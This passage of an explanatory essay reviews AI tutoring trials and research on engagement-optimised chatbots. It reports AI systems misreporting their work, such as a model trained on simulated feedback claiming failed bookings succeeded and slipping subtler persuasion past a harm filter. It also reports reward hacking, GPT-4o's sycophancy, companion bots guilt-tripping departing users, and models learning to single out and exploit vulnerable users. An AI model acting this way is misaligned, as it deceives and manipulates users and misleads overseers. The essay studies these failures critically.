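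These students had set aside time to learn, and copying an answer would not have achieved that. A student who has practice problems to finish, however, may be able to finish them by copying. This difference could explain why similar tools help in one setting and harm in another, but no trial has tested that explanation directly.

Two other trials had encouraging results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit from tools that instructors built for their own courses, including coaches that withheld final answers. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study. The AI tutors decided both what to teach and how.

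### When students like a tutor but do not learn

The Turkish results show why a student's immediate experience is a poor guide to learning. A student who solved 48% more practice problems had good reason to think the chatbot was helping. If its developer had used her ratings or completed exercises as a reward, training would probably have favoured giving answers. Adak and colleagues cite another tutor, Ruffle&Riley, which engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning.

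A tutor that students ignore doesn't help them either. In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Far more were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but that most students don't.

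In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window for its tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the program so that Khanmigo joins in throughout practice, but that change came too late for the trial to test.

Encouragement from people has also had limited success. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading program in elementary schools. Nearly half the children working alone never used it, despite having time set aside. When tutors sat with children to keep them engaged, use rose by only one to four minutes a week, and reading did not improve.

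Enthusiasm and learning can go together. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that pupils rushed to class and asked for more time with Gemini, and those pupils learned more. A developer can reasonably try to make a tutor more appealing, but needs a separate test, taken without the tutor's help, to find out whether pupils are learning anything from the extra use.

### Does endorsement justify the steering?

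A tutor that withholds an answer is mildly paternalistic, because it overrides what the student wants now for the student's own good. The usual defence is that the student would approve on reflection. This defence is strongest when an adult has told the tutor in advance not to give her answers even if she begs, because she chose the method as well as the goal and can change her mind.

A child cannot authorise a tutor in the same way. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained consent from parents and assent, the child's own agreement to take part, from pupils. Parents could approve only the trial as a whole, not each withheld answer, so they relied on the teachers to notice if the tutoring went wrong.

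A child's later gratitude does not by itself justify a tutor's methods, because education helps to form the adult who makes that judgement, and people can also come to approve of things that a skilful agent has persuaded them to accept. A better test is whether they would still approve after a full explanation of what the agent did and why. "I gave you hints because practice helps you learn" should pass, provided that it is true. A tutor that also used hints to keep children online for longer would have to explain that purpose too.

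Endorsement matters less as a justification when a course is compulsory. The Tennessee pupils had to attend their remedial sessions whether or not they wanted to improve at maths. The school's responsibility for their education justifies that requirement better than a guess about what they would approve of. That responsibility also limits what the tutor may do. A school's decision to require maths practice does not permit the tutor to promote other products or to message pupils at weekends to increase use.

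A school that compels children to use a tutor should also have good evidence that it helps. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, says the number to "anchor on" is 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect for pupils who took part for a full year. A school deciding whether to adopt the program also needs to know the average effect of assigning pupils to it, which was less than half as large. In a smaller experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos and other researchers varied whether pupils had to use an AI tutor after making mistakes. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

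The hardest case is a student who wants only the answer. One Tennessee pupil told Khanmigo to give the answer because the question had already been marked wrong, so there was no point in doing it again. This is a reasonable complaint about how the exercise was scored, and another hint does not address it. Other students may want to check their work or have run out of ideas. Fischer and colleagues' results suggest that a tutor that treats every such request as laziness will sometimes withhold help the student would have learned from.

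A sensible tutor might offer an adult a hint, explain why, and then give the answer if she still wants it. A teacher might set a stricter rule for a class, such as two attempts first. But if a student understands the tutor's purpose and still rejects it, the operator cannot justify withholding the answer by claiming that she endorses that purpose. The operator would need another justification, such as the course rules or good evidence that withholding answers helps students like her.

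## Engagement as the objective

Some operators want people to keep talking to an agent and come back to it, which is a simpler goal than making a sale or teaching a pupil. Engagement is measured use of a system, such as replies, conversation length and return visits. Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or designing a system so that measured use rises. An operator can do this without instructing the agent to hold people's attention.

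### Four measures

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, define four measures for Chai, an app in which people talk to characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional people:

- **Mean conversation length** = user messages ÷ conversations
- **Retry rate** = replies the user asked the chatbot to rewrite ÷ all replies
- **Star rating** = rated replies with at least S stars ÷ all rated replies
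- **Day-X retention** = users active on day X after their first conversation ÷ all users who started

A few very long conversations can dominate an average. If three conversations contain 4, 6 and 50 user messages, the mean is 20, although two of the three were short. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore limited the mean to conversations of up to 100 messages. This made the figure steadier but excluded the longest conversations, where compulsive use would be easiest to find.

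Companies often want to raise retention more than any other measure, according to Irvine and colleagues, but it is slow and expensive to test. To measure day-30 retention, a company has to keep a group of new users on the same chatbot for a month. Developers therefore often work with quicker measures and hope that improving them also improves retention.

### XiaoIce and the Alexa Prize

Microsoft launched the social chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that the developers optimised the chatbot for conversation-turns per session. The average rose from 5 turns in the first version to 23 two years later. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's own study.

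Zhou and colleagues knew that an agent could game a count of turns. A reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may draw one more message, but people soon tire of a chatbot that talks like that. The researchers argued that averaging over one to six months rules out many such tricks. Averaging also rewards useful skills, such as controlling the lights, which shorten a conversation but bring people back. However, people who give up on the chatbot stop contributing sessions, so the average could rise because bored users had left. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the number of active users, which would reveal that loss.

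In one of Zhou and colleagues' sample conversations, a tired user says good night to XiaoIce while she waits for a late train. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet, and she admits that she isn't either. When she tries again to say good night, XiaoIce tells her it is almost time to say good morning. The conversation runs to more than 30 turns and covers a recent break-up. Zhou and colleagues present it as a success, and the user may have agreed, but the number of turns would have been just as high if she had badly needed to sleep. The longest text conversation in their records lasted over 29 hours. To protect users' health, they ended each session after 30 minutes.

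Amazon set a similar target for the Alexa Prize, a contest it announced in 2016 for university teams building chatbots. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) describes the grand challenge as keeping a user in conversation for 20 minutes. The 2017 winner averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds in the final. Amazon also used users' ratings, and chose two finalists on those alone, according to *Conversational AI* (2018). *Athena 2.0* (2021) reports that a later team had to aim for an average rating of 4 out of 5 as well as the 20 minutes. A chatbot that keeps people talking against their wishes should get lower ratings, but only about a fifth of that team's users left a rating.

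### How Chai selected its replies

Irvine and colleagues give the clearest published account of engagement optimisation in a commercial product. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue made its replies bland. They improved it in three steps:

1. **Labelling.** They marked replies in past conversations as engaging or not, using only what the user did next.
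2. **Reward model.** They trained a smaller model, based on GPT-2, to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.
3. **Selection.** For each new message, the chatbot writes N candidate replies, usually four. The reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

The third step, best-of-N selection, leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, so the chatbot still produces the same range of replies, and the reward model filters them.

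The simplest label depends on a number K. A reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. For a conversation with n replies, the label y of reply i is:

- y = 1 for i = 1, …, n − K
- y = 0 for i = n − K + 1, …, n

In a conversation with ten replies and K = 1, replies 1 to 9 each get a 1 because the user answered them, and reply 10 gets a 0 because she did not. With K = 2, replies 9 and 10 would both get a 0. The formula printed in the paper ends the range of replies that get a 1 at n − K + 1 instead of n − K, so the ranges overlap and reply 10 would be both engaging and not engaging. The paper's description in words resolves this, because it defines K = 1 as the case in which a reply is engaging if the user answers at all.

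The labels don't reflect why the user answered or stopped answering. Reply 4 gets a 1 if the character insults her and she protests, while reply 10 gets a 0 if it settles the problem she came with and she puts her phone away content.

Selecting among candidate replies can make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose one candidate in ten is a hook, such as "Before you go, there's something I never told you", and the reward model always scores hooks highest. A chatbot that generated only one reply would use a hook 10% of the time. With four candidates, the chance that at least one is a hook is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With sixteen, it is 81%.

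### What the live tests found

Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. They report that the reward model made conversations up to 70% longer and raised day-30 retention by more than 30%. Both figures are relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would bring that to 13.

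One month-long test compared three reward models with the plain chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a rewrite | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people typing lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Retention rose about twice as much when replies were chosen because people did not want them rewritten, though conversations hardly got longer. Conversation length and retention are therefore different targets, even in an app built for entertainment. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way.

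Conversation length also depends on factors unrelated to what the chatbot writes. When the researchers added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter.

In Irvine and colleagues' study, a company tested its own product, and the paper still has placeholders for a few results. But users were randomly assigned to large groups, so the study is good evidence that selecting replies based on user behaviour changes that behaviour. The researchers did not ask users whether they were glad of the extra conversation.

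### What kinds of reply win

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, looked at the replies themselves. They used conversations between the public and BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, and applied the same method with twenty candidates per reply. They compared several definitions of a good reply:

| A reply was good if the user's next message… | Controversial | Unfriendly | Judges' preference over the original |
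|---|---|---|---|
| (original chatbot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | n/a |
| existed at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| had at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12 points |
| was joyful and had at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 points |

Optimising for the first definition, which is Chai's label with K = 1, produced more controversial and unfriendly replies, and human judges liked the results no better than the original chatbot's. Pang and colleagues suggest that the system may have been provoking people into answering once more. Rewarding joyful answers halved the share of controversial replies.

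The 20-word definition is harder to interpret because the judges liked its replies best, yet more of them were unfriendly. A system can become both more appealing on average and more antagonistic, and an average rating would show only the improvement. A language model identified which replies were controversial or unfriendly, and it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.

Meta later trained its own assistant on a different signal, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose it because it was quick to collect and correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of the assistant's replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

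Researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving hearts a small weight raised their rate by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Hearts are rare, so the larger gain means about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one.

Users often react to a friendly farewell with a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% under the larger weight, and it sometimes said goodbye at every turn to someone who had not finished talking. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The signal was chosen for its link with retention, but it made the model cut conversations short. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing what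 the reward was meant to encourage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

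The update combined changes to memory, training data and the use of feedback, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

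Some invented numbers show how this can happen when a developer adds rewards together:

| Reply | Primary reward | User rating | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the candid reply under the first weighting and the flattering one under the second, even though the replies and people's opinions of them are the same. OpenAI has not published its actual weighting.

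The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive figures than to the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward had trained the model to please people in the moment, which also earns good ratings of that kind.

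OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

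Return visits may also have influenced the decision to release this version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. Four of them said users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to it than to the alternatives. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but does not mention daily return.

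### What companies are known to measure

Operators of companion chatbots, which offer a persistent character and a continuing relationship, have a financial reason to encourage use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that they earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. According to research cited in *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), fewer than 5% of users subscribe, which increases the pressure to sell advertising. At the time of Irvine and colleagues' study, Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, so more absorbing conversations would also have led more people to reach the limit.

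Companies that offer general assistants have more mixed incentives. Each reply costs money to compute, and an extra hour of conversation with a flat-rate subscriber earns nothing unless it makes her more likely to renew. An extra hour with a free user who sees advertisements can bring in revenue.

OpenAI's public statements consistently indicate that it watches how regularly people use its products. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that OpenAI cares more about whether people finish what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, but that it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. In an interview for BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, was asked to divide 100 points among measures such as users, revenue and retention. He gave them all to long-term retention, though he also said that no single measure is enough to optimise.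 OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as signs of the company's growth.

In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin describe source code from the website of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI. The Washington Post obtained and verified the code, which contained instructions for companion characters. One told a character to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another told a character to revive a stalled conversation with "a fun question or a random story".

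Other reports rest on people whom the journalists do not name:

- Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because of competition. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.
- Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend conversing with Grok. xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.
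- ChatGPT missed an internal target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relates.

These accounts are plausible and fit the companies' public statements, but a target for daily users does not show how a company trained its model. Turley attributes about a third of ChatGPT's growth to removing obstacles such as the need to log in, a third to features such as search, and a third to better models. A company could therefore meet an ambitious target without rewarding replies that cling to the user. The xAI instructions are stronger evidence because they specified how the characters should behave.

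### The argument that the objective is unsafe

The case against engagement as an objective has four premises:

1. Optimisation raises whatever it measures.
2. A count of replies or visits includes each one, whatever caused it.
3. Some replies and visits come from guilt, worry or compulsion.
4. A language model is capable of the behaviour that provokes them.

If all four are true and no other reward or rule prevents it, optimisation will favour such behaviour wherever it leads to more use than the alternatives, even if no one at the company intends this.

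Chai's live tests support the first premise, and the second follows from the formulas. De Freitas and colleagues provide evidence for the other two. In 1,200 conversations with popular companion apps, they had GPT-4o play the user and then say goodbye. The apps used an emotional tactic in 37% of cases, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the increase.

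The audit does not show where the apps' behaviour came from. An operator may have written it into the instructions, or the model may have learned it from romantic fiction. Pang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause, because they changed only the rule for selecting replies and the share of provocative replies rose. Researchers have also shown in simulation that models can learn to manipulate users when training rewards users' approval.

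The argument shows that engagement is an unsafe objective on its own, but not that most extra use is unwanted. Many people talk for longer because the conversation is good, and judges found that some of the signals Pang and colleagues tested improved the replies. The amount of harm depends on how often provocation increases engagement more than quality does, and on how much weight the developer gives to other rewards.

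### Does long-run retention solve the problem?

The best reply to this argument is that it applies only to short-term measures of engagement. A user who feels guilty may stay for another ten minutes tonight and delete the app next week. If people leave products they regret using, a company that aims to keep users for months has a reason to avoid such tricks. Turley makes this case when he describes users returning after three months as a sign of "durable" value, and Zhou and colleagues made a similar case for XiaoIce.

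There is evidence that serving users well helps to retain them. In Chai's month-long test, retention rose more with a reward model designed to avoid replies that people wanted rewritten than with one designed simply to keep them talking. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, although the study measured intentions, not whether anyone left. ChatGPT's retention also rises over time, as some people who had stopped using it come back months later. Turley attributes this to people gradually discovering more uses for it. Usefulness explains their return more easily than compulsion does, since they had managed without it.

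If the employees' account is right, the April 2025 update suggests the opposite, because people came back more often to a version that OpenAI withdrew within days as too sycophantic. A defender of retention can answer that daily return during a test is still a short-term measure, and that users would have tired of the flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update too soon to test whether they would have.

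Regret reduces retention only when people can act on it. Dependence is use that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces or harms other parts of life. A dependent user may regret every visit and still be among the most reliably retained. Attachment to a character can have a similar effect, as can the prospect of losing years of stored memories by switching to a rival. Retention is therefore least informative about these users, who are the argument's main concern.

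An average retention rate can hide harm to users. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 new users would normally remain after three months. A change to the chatbot drives away 30 of those 500 because they dislike its clingy manner, but keeps 60 others who want to leave and can't bring themselves to. Retention rises from 50% to 53%, which looks like an improvement, even though every user the change affected is worse off.

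Retention is also hard to train on because it arrives months later and no single reply determines it. Han and colleagues warn that signals as distant as retention can be much harder to model than a reaction to one message, which is part of why they trained on hearts. Hearts correlated with retention before training, but once they became part of the reward, the model learned to say goodbye to people who were still talking. Even a company that cares about the long run may train its model on a more immediate signal, and the argument applies fully to that signal.

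## Manipulation: what it is and how systems come to do it

Training an agent for engagement is most worrying when it teaches the agent to hold people's attention through manipulation. Roughly, manipulation is influence that works by staying hidden or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and which chatbots count as manipulative depends on the definition used.

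Suppose a user says good night to a companion chatbot. Its reply might keep her talking in any of these ways:

| What the chatbot does | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| Reminds her, truthfully, that the meteor shower she hoped to see starts in ten minutes | Persuasion: it gives her a reason she can weigh |
| Invents the meteor shower | Deception: it gives her a false belief |
| Tells her that nobody else is such good company | Flattery: it pleases her |
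| Says it will be miserable all night without her | Guilt trip: it puts emotional pressure on her |
| Threatens to delete two years of her diary if she goes | Coercion: it leaves her only one acceptable choice |

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat deception as one kind of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, agree and point out that people can also manipulate others by saying only true things. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can talk about recent plane crashes.

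Flattery is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charming someone into wanting to please you among the tactics people ordinarily call manipulative. But a compliment can be true and may not affect any decision. It becomes manipulative when it leads the user to stay in the conversation, or to trust bad advice, for reasons unrelated to the merits of either.

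### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes decisions. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Their main objection to manipulation is that it undermines autonomy, because the person acts for reasons she cannot recognise. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need to test for a loss of autonomy instead of assuming one.

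The guilt trip is a standard counterexample to this definition, because a chatbot that begs a user not to leave hides very little. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. They say that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if the target does not notice the strategy.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be open, but acknowledges that defining it as hidden would avoid a problem. It is hard to say what is wrong with an open influence if the person acts willingly, and if she acts unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Klenk responds by defining manipulation as careless influence. In a later version of this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the manipulator disregards whether the method shows the target any reason to do what the manipulator wants. On this account, the begging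 chatbot is manipulative if it would beg whether or not the user had any reason to stay.

Secrecy is also hard to judge in software. A user may know that she is talking to a machine but not how developers trained it or what they rewarded. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear which of these kinds of ignorance should make a system count as covert. If all of them did, nearly every chatbot would be covert.

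### Bypassing or exploiting reason

Another group of theories defines manipulation by its effect on reasoning. One version defines it as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover subliminal messages and hypnosis but miss most everyday manipulation, since a person being guilt-tripped is still thinking. A broader version counts any non-rational influence, which would include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and even dressing well for an interview.

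More recent accounts focus on whether the influence makes someone's reasoning worse. The philosopher Massimo Renzo describes manipulation as using people's ability to act on reasons in order to make them respond to those reasons badly. In his early version, Robert Noggle says that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as guilt out of proportion to anything she has done. A user's guilt about abandoning a chatbot for the night fits this description well. The account fits nagging less well, because nagging can wear people down without misleading them about anything.

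Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow, for example, proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The rough definition at the start of this section has the same structure. It covers both the invented meteor shower and the guilt trip but doesn't explain what they have in common. Others, such as Shlomo Cohen, deny that any strict definition is possible and judge cases by how closely they resemble clear ones.

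### Four criteria for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues review these debates and propose four criteria for describing manipulation by AI, without combining them into a fixed definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and checking for a path from the system's action, through some feature of the user, to the reward. For example, if a chatbot can make users feel guilty and guilt makes them reply, rewarding replies creates an incentive to cause guilt. The system may never act on this incentive, perhaps because it has too little training to discover the tactic. A system that plans over many conversations has more opportunities to influence users, because effects such as addiction take more than one turn to develop.

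A system has intent, in this technical sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect an objective.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If the influence is open, they would call it persuasion when the user accepts it and coercion when she does not.

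To measure harm, researchers must compare what happened to the user with what would otherwise have happened. This is difficult because users' moods and opinions change anyway, and because people may disagree about whether a change was bad. A definition that counted all deliberate influence as manipulation would avoid this difficulty, but it would also classify a program that picks maths exercises to change what pupils believe about maths as manipulative.

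### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention, and Carroll and colleagues give a reason for including it. During training, a model tries many different replies, and one of them may be a covert, harmful guilt trip that earns a high reward. If the model does not do this consistently, calling it manipulative seems too harsh. Someone who thinks that only people have intentions could add that a chatbot is a tool, so any manipulation is the operator's. That view fits cases in which an operator tells a character to act jealous, as xAI's instructions did.

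The opposing answer is that influence can be manipulative without anyone intending it. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* argues this about website design. A design can have the function of influencing people in a certain way, so that the influence is no accident, even if no one at the company intended it. The same could be true of a chatbot's clingy goodbye. If a company keeps retraining its chatbot on the replies that hold users longest, the goodbye survives because it keeps users in the conversation, even if nobody at the company has read it.

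A compromise is to define intent by what a system does. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, say that intent in an AI system does not require human-like reasoning, and that it separates systematic manipulation from incidental manipulation. One possible test, described by Carroll and colleagues, is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. For example, a developer could make simulated users leave at the first sign of a guilt trip and see whether the model stops guilt-tripping them.

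The functional answer is more practical for judging a chatbot's messages, because outsiders can observe a pattern in the messages more easily than a plan behind them. Blame is a separate matter, and Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for their systems whatever intentions the systems have. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at the designers' intentions, the purpose of the product or the harm someone could have foreseen, as in a negligence case.

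### An experiment with simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to manipulate users when nobody had asked it to. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and improved it in rounds:

1. The model talked with simulated users, starting from scenarios that another language model had written.
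2. A language model playing each user rated the replies. The best-rated conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated as a thumbs-down.
3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. It suits this kind of feedback because it does not need two competing replies to the same message.
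4. The updated model began the next round, and training continued until ratings stopped rising.

There were four settings, with 128,000 starting scenarios in all:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing | To say the booking worked, ignore the failure or cast doubt on the trip |
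| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that the user was more likely to do it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model had behaved well, apart from some of its advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the booking setting, users tended to give the model bad ratings when it was honest about an error.

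In these tests every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit. That assumption is reasonable for the booking setting, since no customer can see a hidden failure, but many people in real therapy would appreciate an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users. The exploitable ones had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

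A model can get more reward by treating exploitable users differently, even when they are too few to change how it treats everybody. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sensible advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that advises everyone sensibly gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the users apart gets all 100.

The result was similar when the backgrounds did not explicitly describe anyone as gullible, provided that something else distinguished the two groups. A real chatbot with a memory of past conversations could have plenty of clues for telling such users apart.

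Standard tests largely missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely moved, even for models trained only on exploitable users. In the therapy setting, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original. A benchmark can't measure how a model treats the kind of user it has learned to exploit if the test includes no such users.

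### Why the safeguards partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking. Most likely, the safety examples taught good behaviour in general but did not remove the extra reward for treating certain users differently.

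Filtering the conversations with another language model before training worked better. GPT-4o mini read each conversation and vetoed those it judged harmful. The researchers tried giving this judge a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale for harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

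In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded. Users still disliked hearing about errors, so talking them out of booking became the best way to earn approval. The model learned to do this, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge often did not flag this subtler tactic.

The filter failed differently in the therapy and politics settings, where the judge recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. Slightly too much encouragement may look acceptable in a single conversation, but thousands of such examples push the model in the same direction.

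### What the experiment says about intent and real users

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often included plans to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. The researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning, so its reasoning had changed as a side effect of rewarding its replies.

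The model's behaviour is firmer evidence of intent than its written reasoning, which may not be what produces its answers. When the researchers gave the model two versions of the same user with different character traits, it treated them differently. This is a systematic pattern of the kind Franklin and colleagues describe, although it does not prove that the model was planning.

The main limitation is that no real person took part. The advice setting was also artificial, because simulated users who did the harmful thing always enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about manipulation that builds up over weeks.

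Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and a different training method gave similar results in early tests. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which training on people's judgements taught models to convince those people that wrong answers were right. However, the evidence that models pick out vulnerable users comes from simulation. GPT-4o flattered everyone after its April 2025 update, which is a different behaviour.

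### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied goodbyes in conversations with deployed chatbots because a goodbye signals to the app that the user is about to leave. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% contained a goodbye, as did more than half of the longest ones.

Their audit covered 200 replies from each of six apps. Each reply followed a short conversation and a scripted goodbye, and two researchers classified it. They judged 59% of replies manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The overall figure of 37% covers these five apps and excludes the sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies.

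De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit |
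|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says the user's departure will hurt it | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

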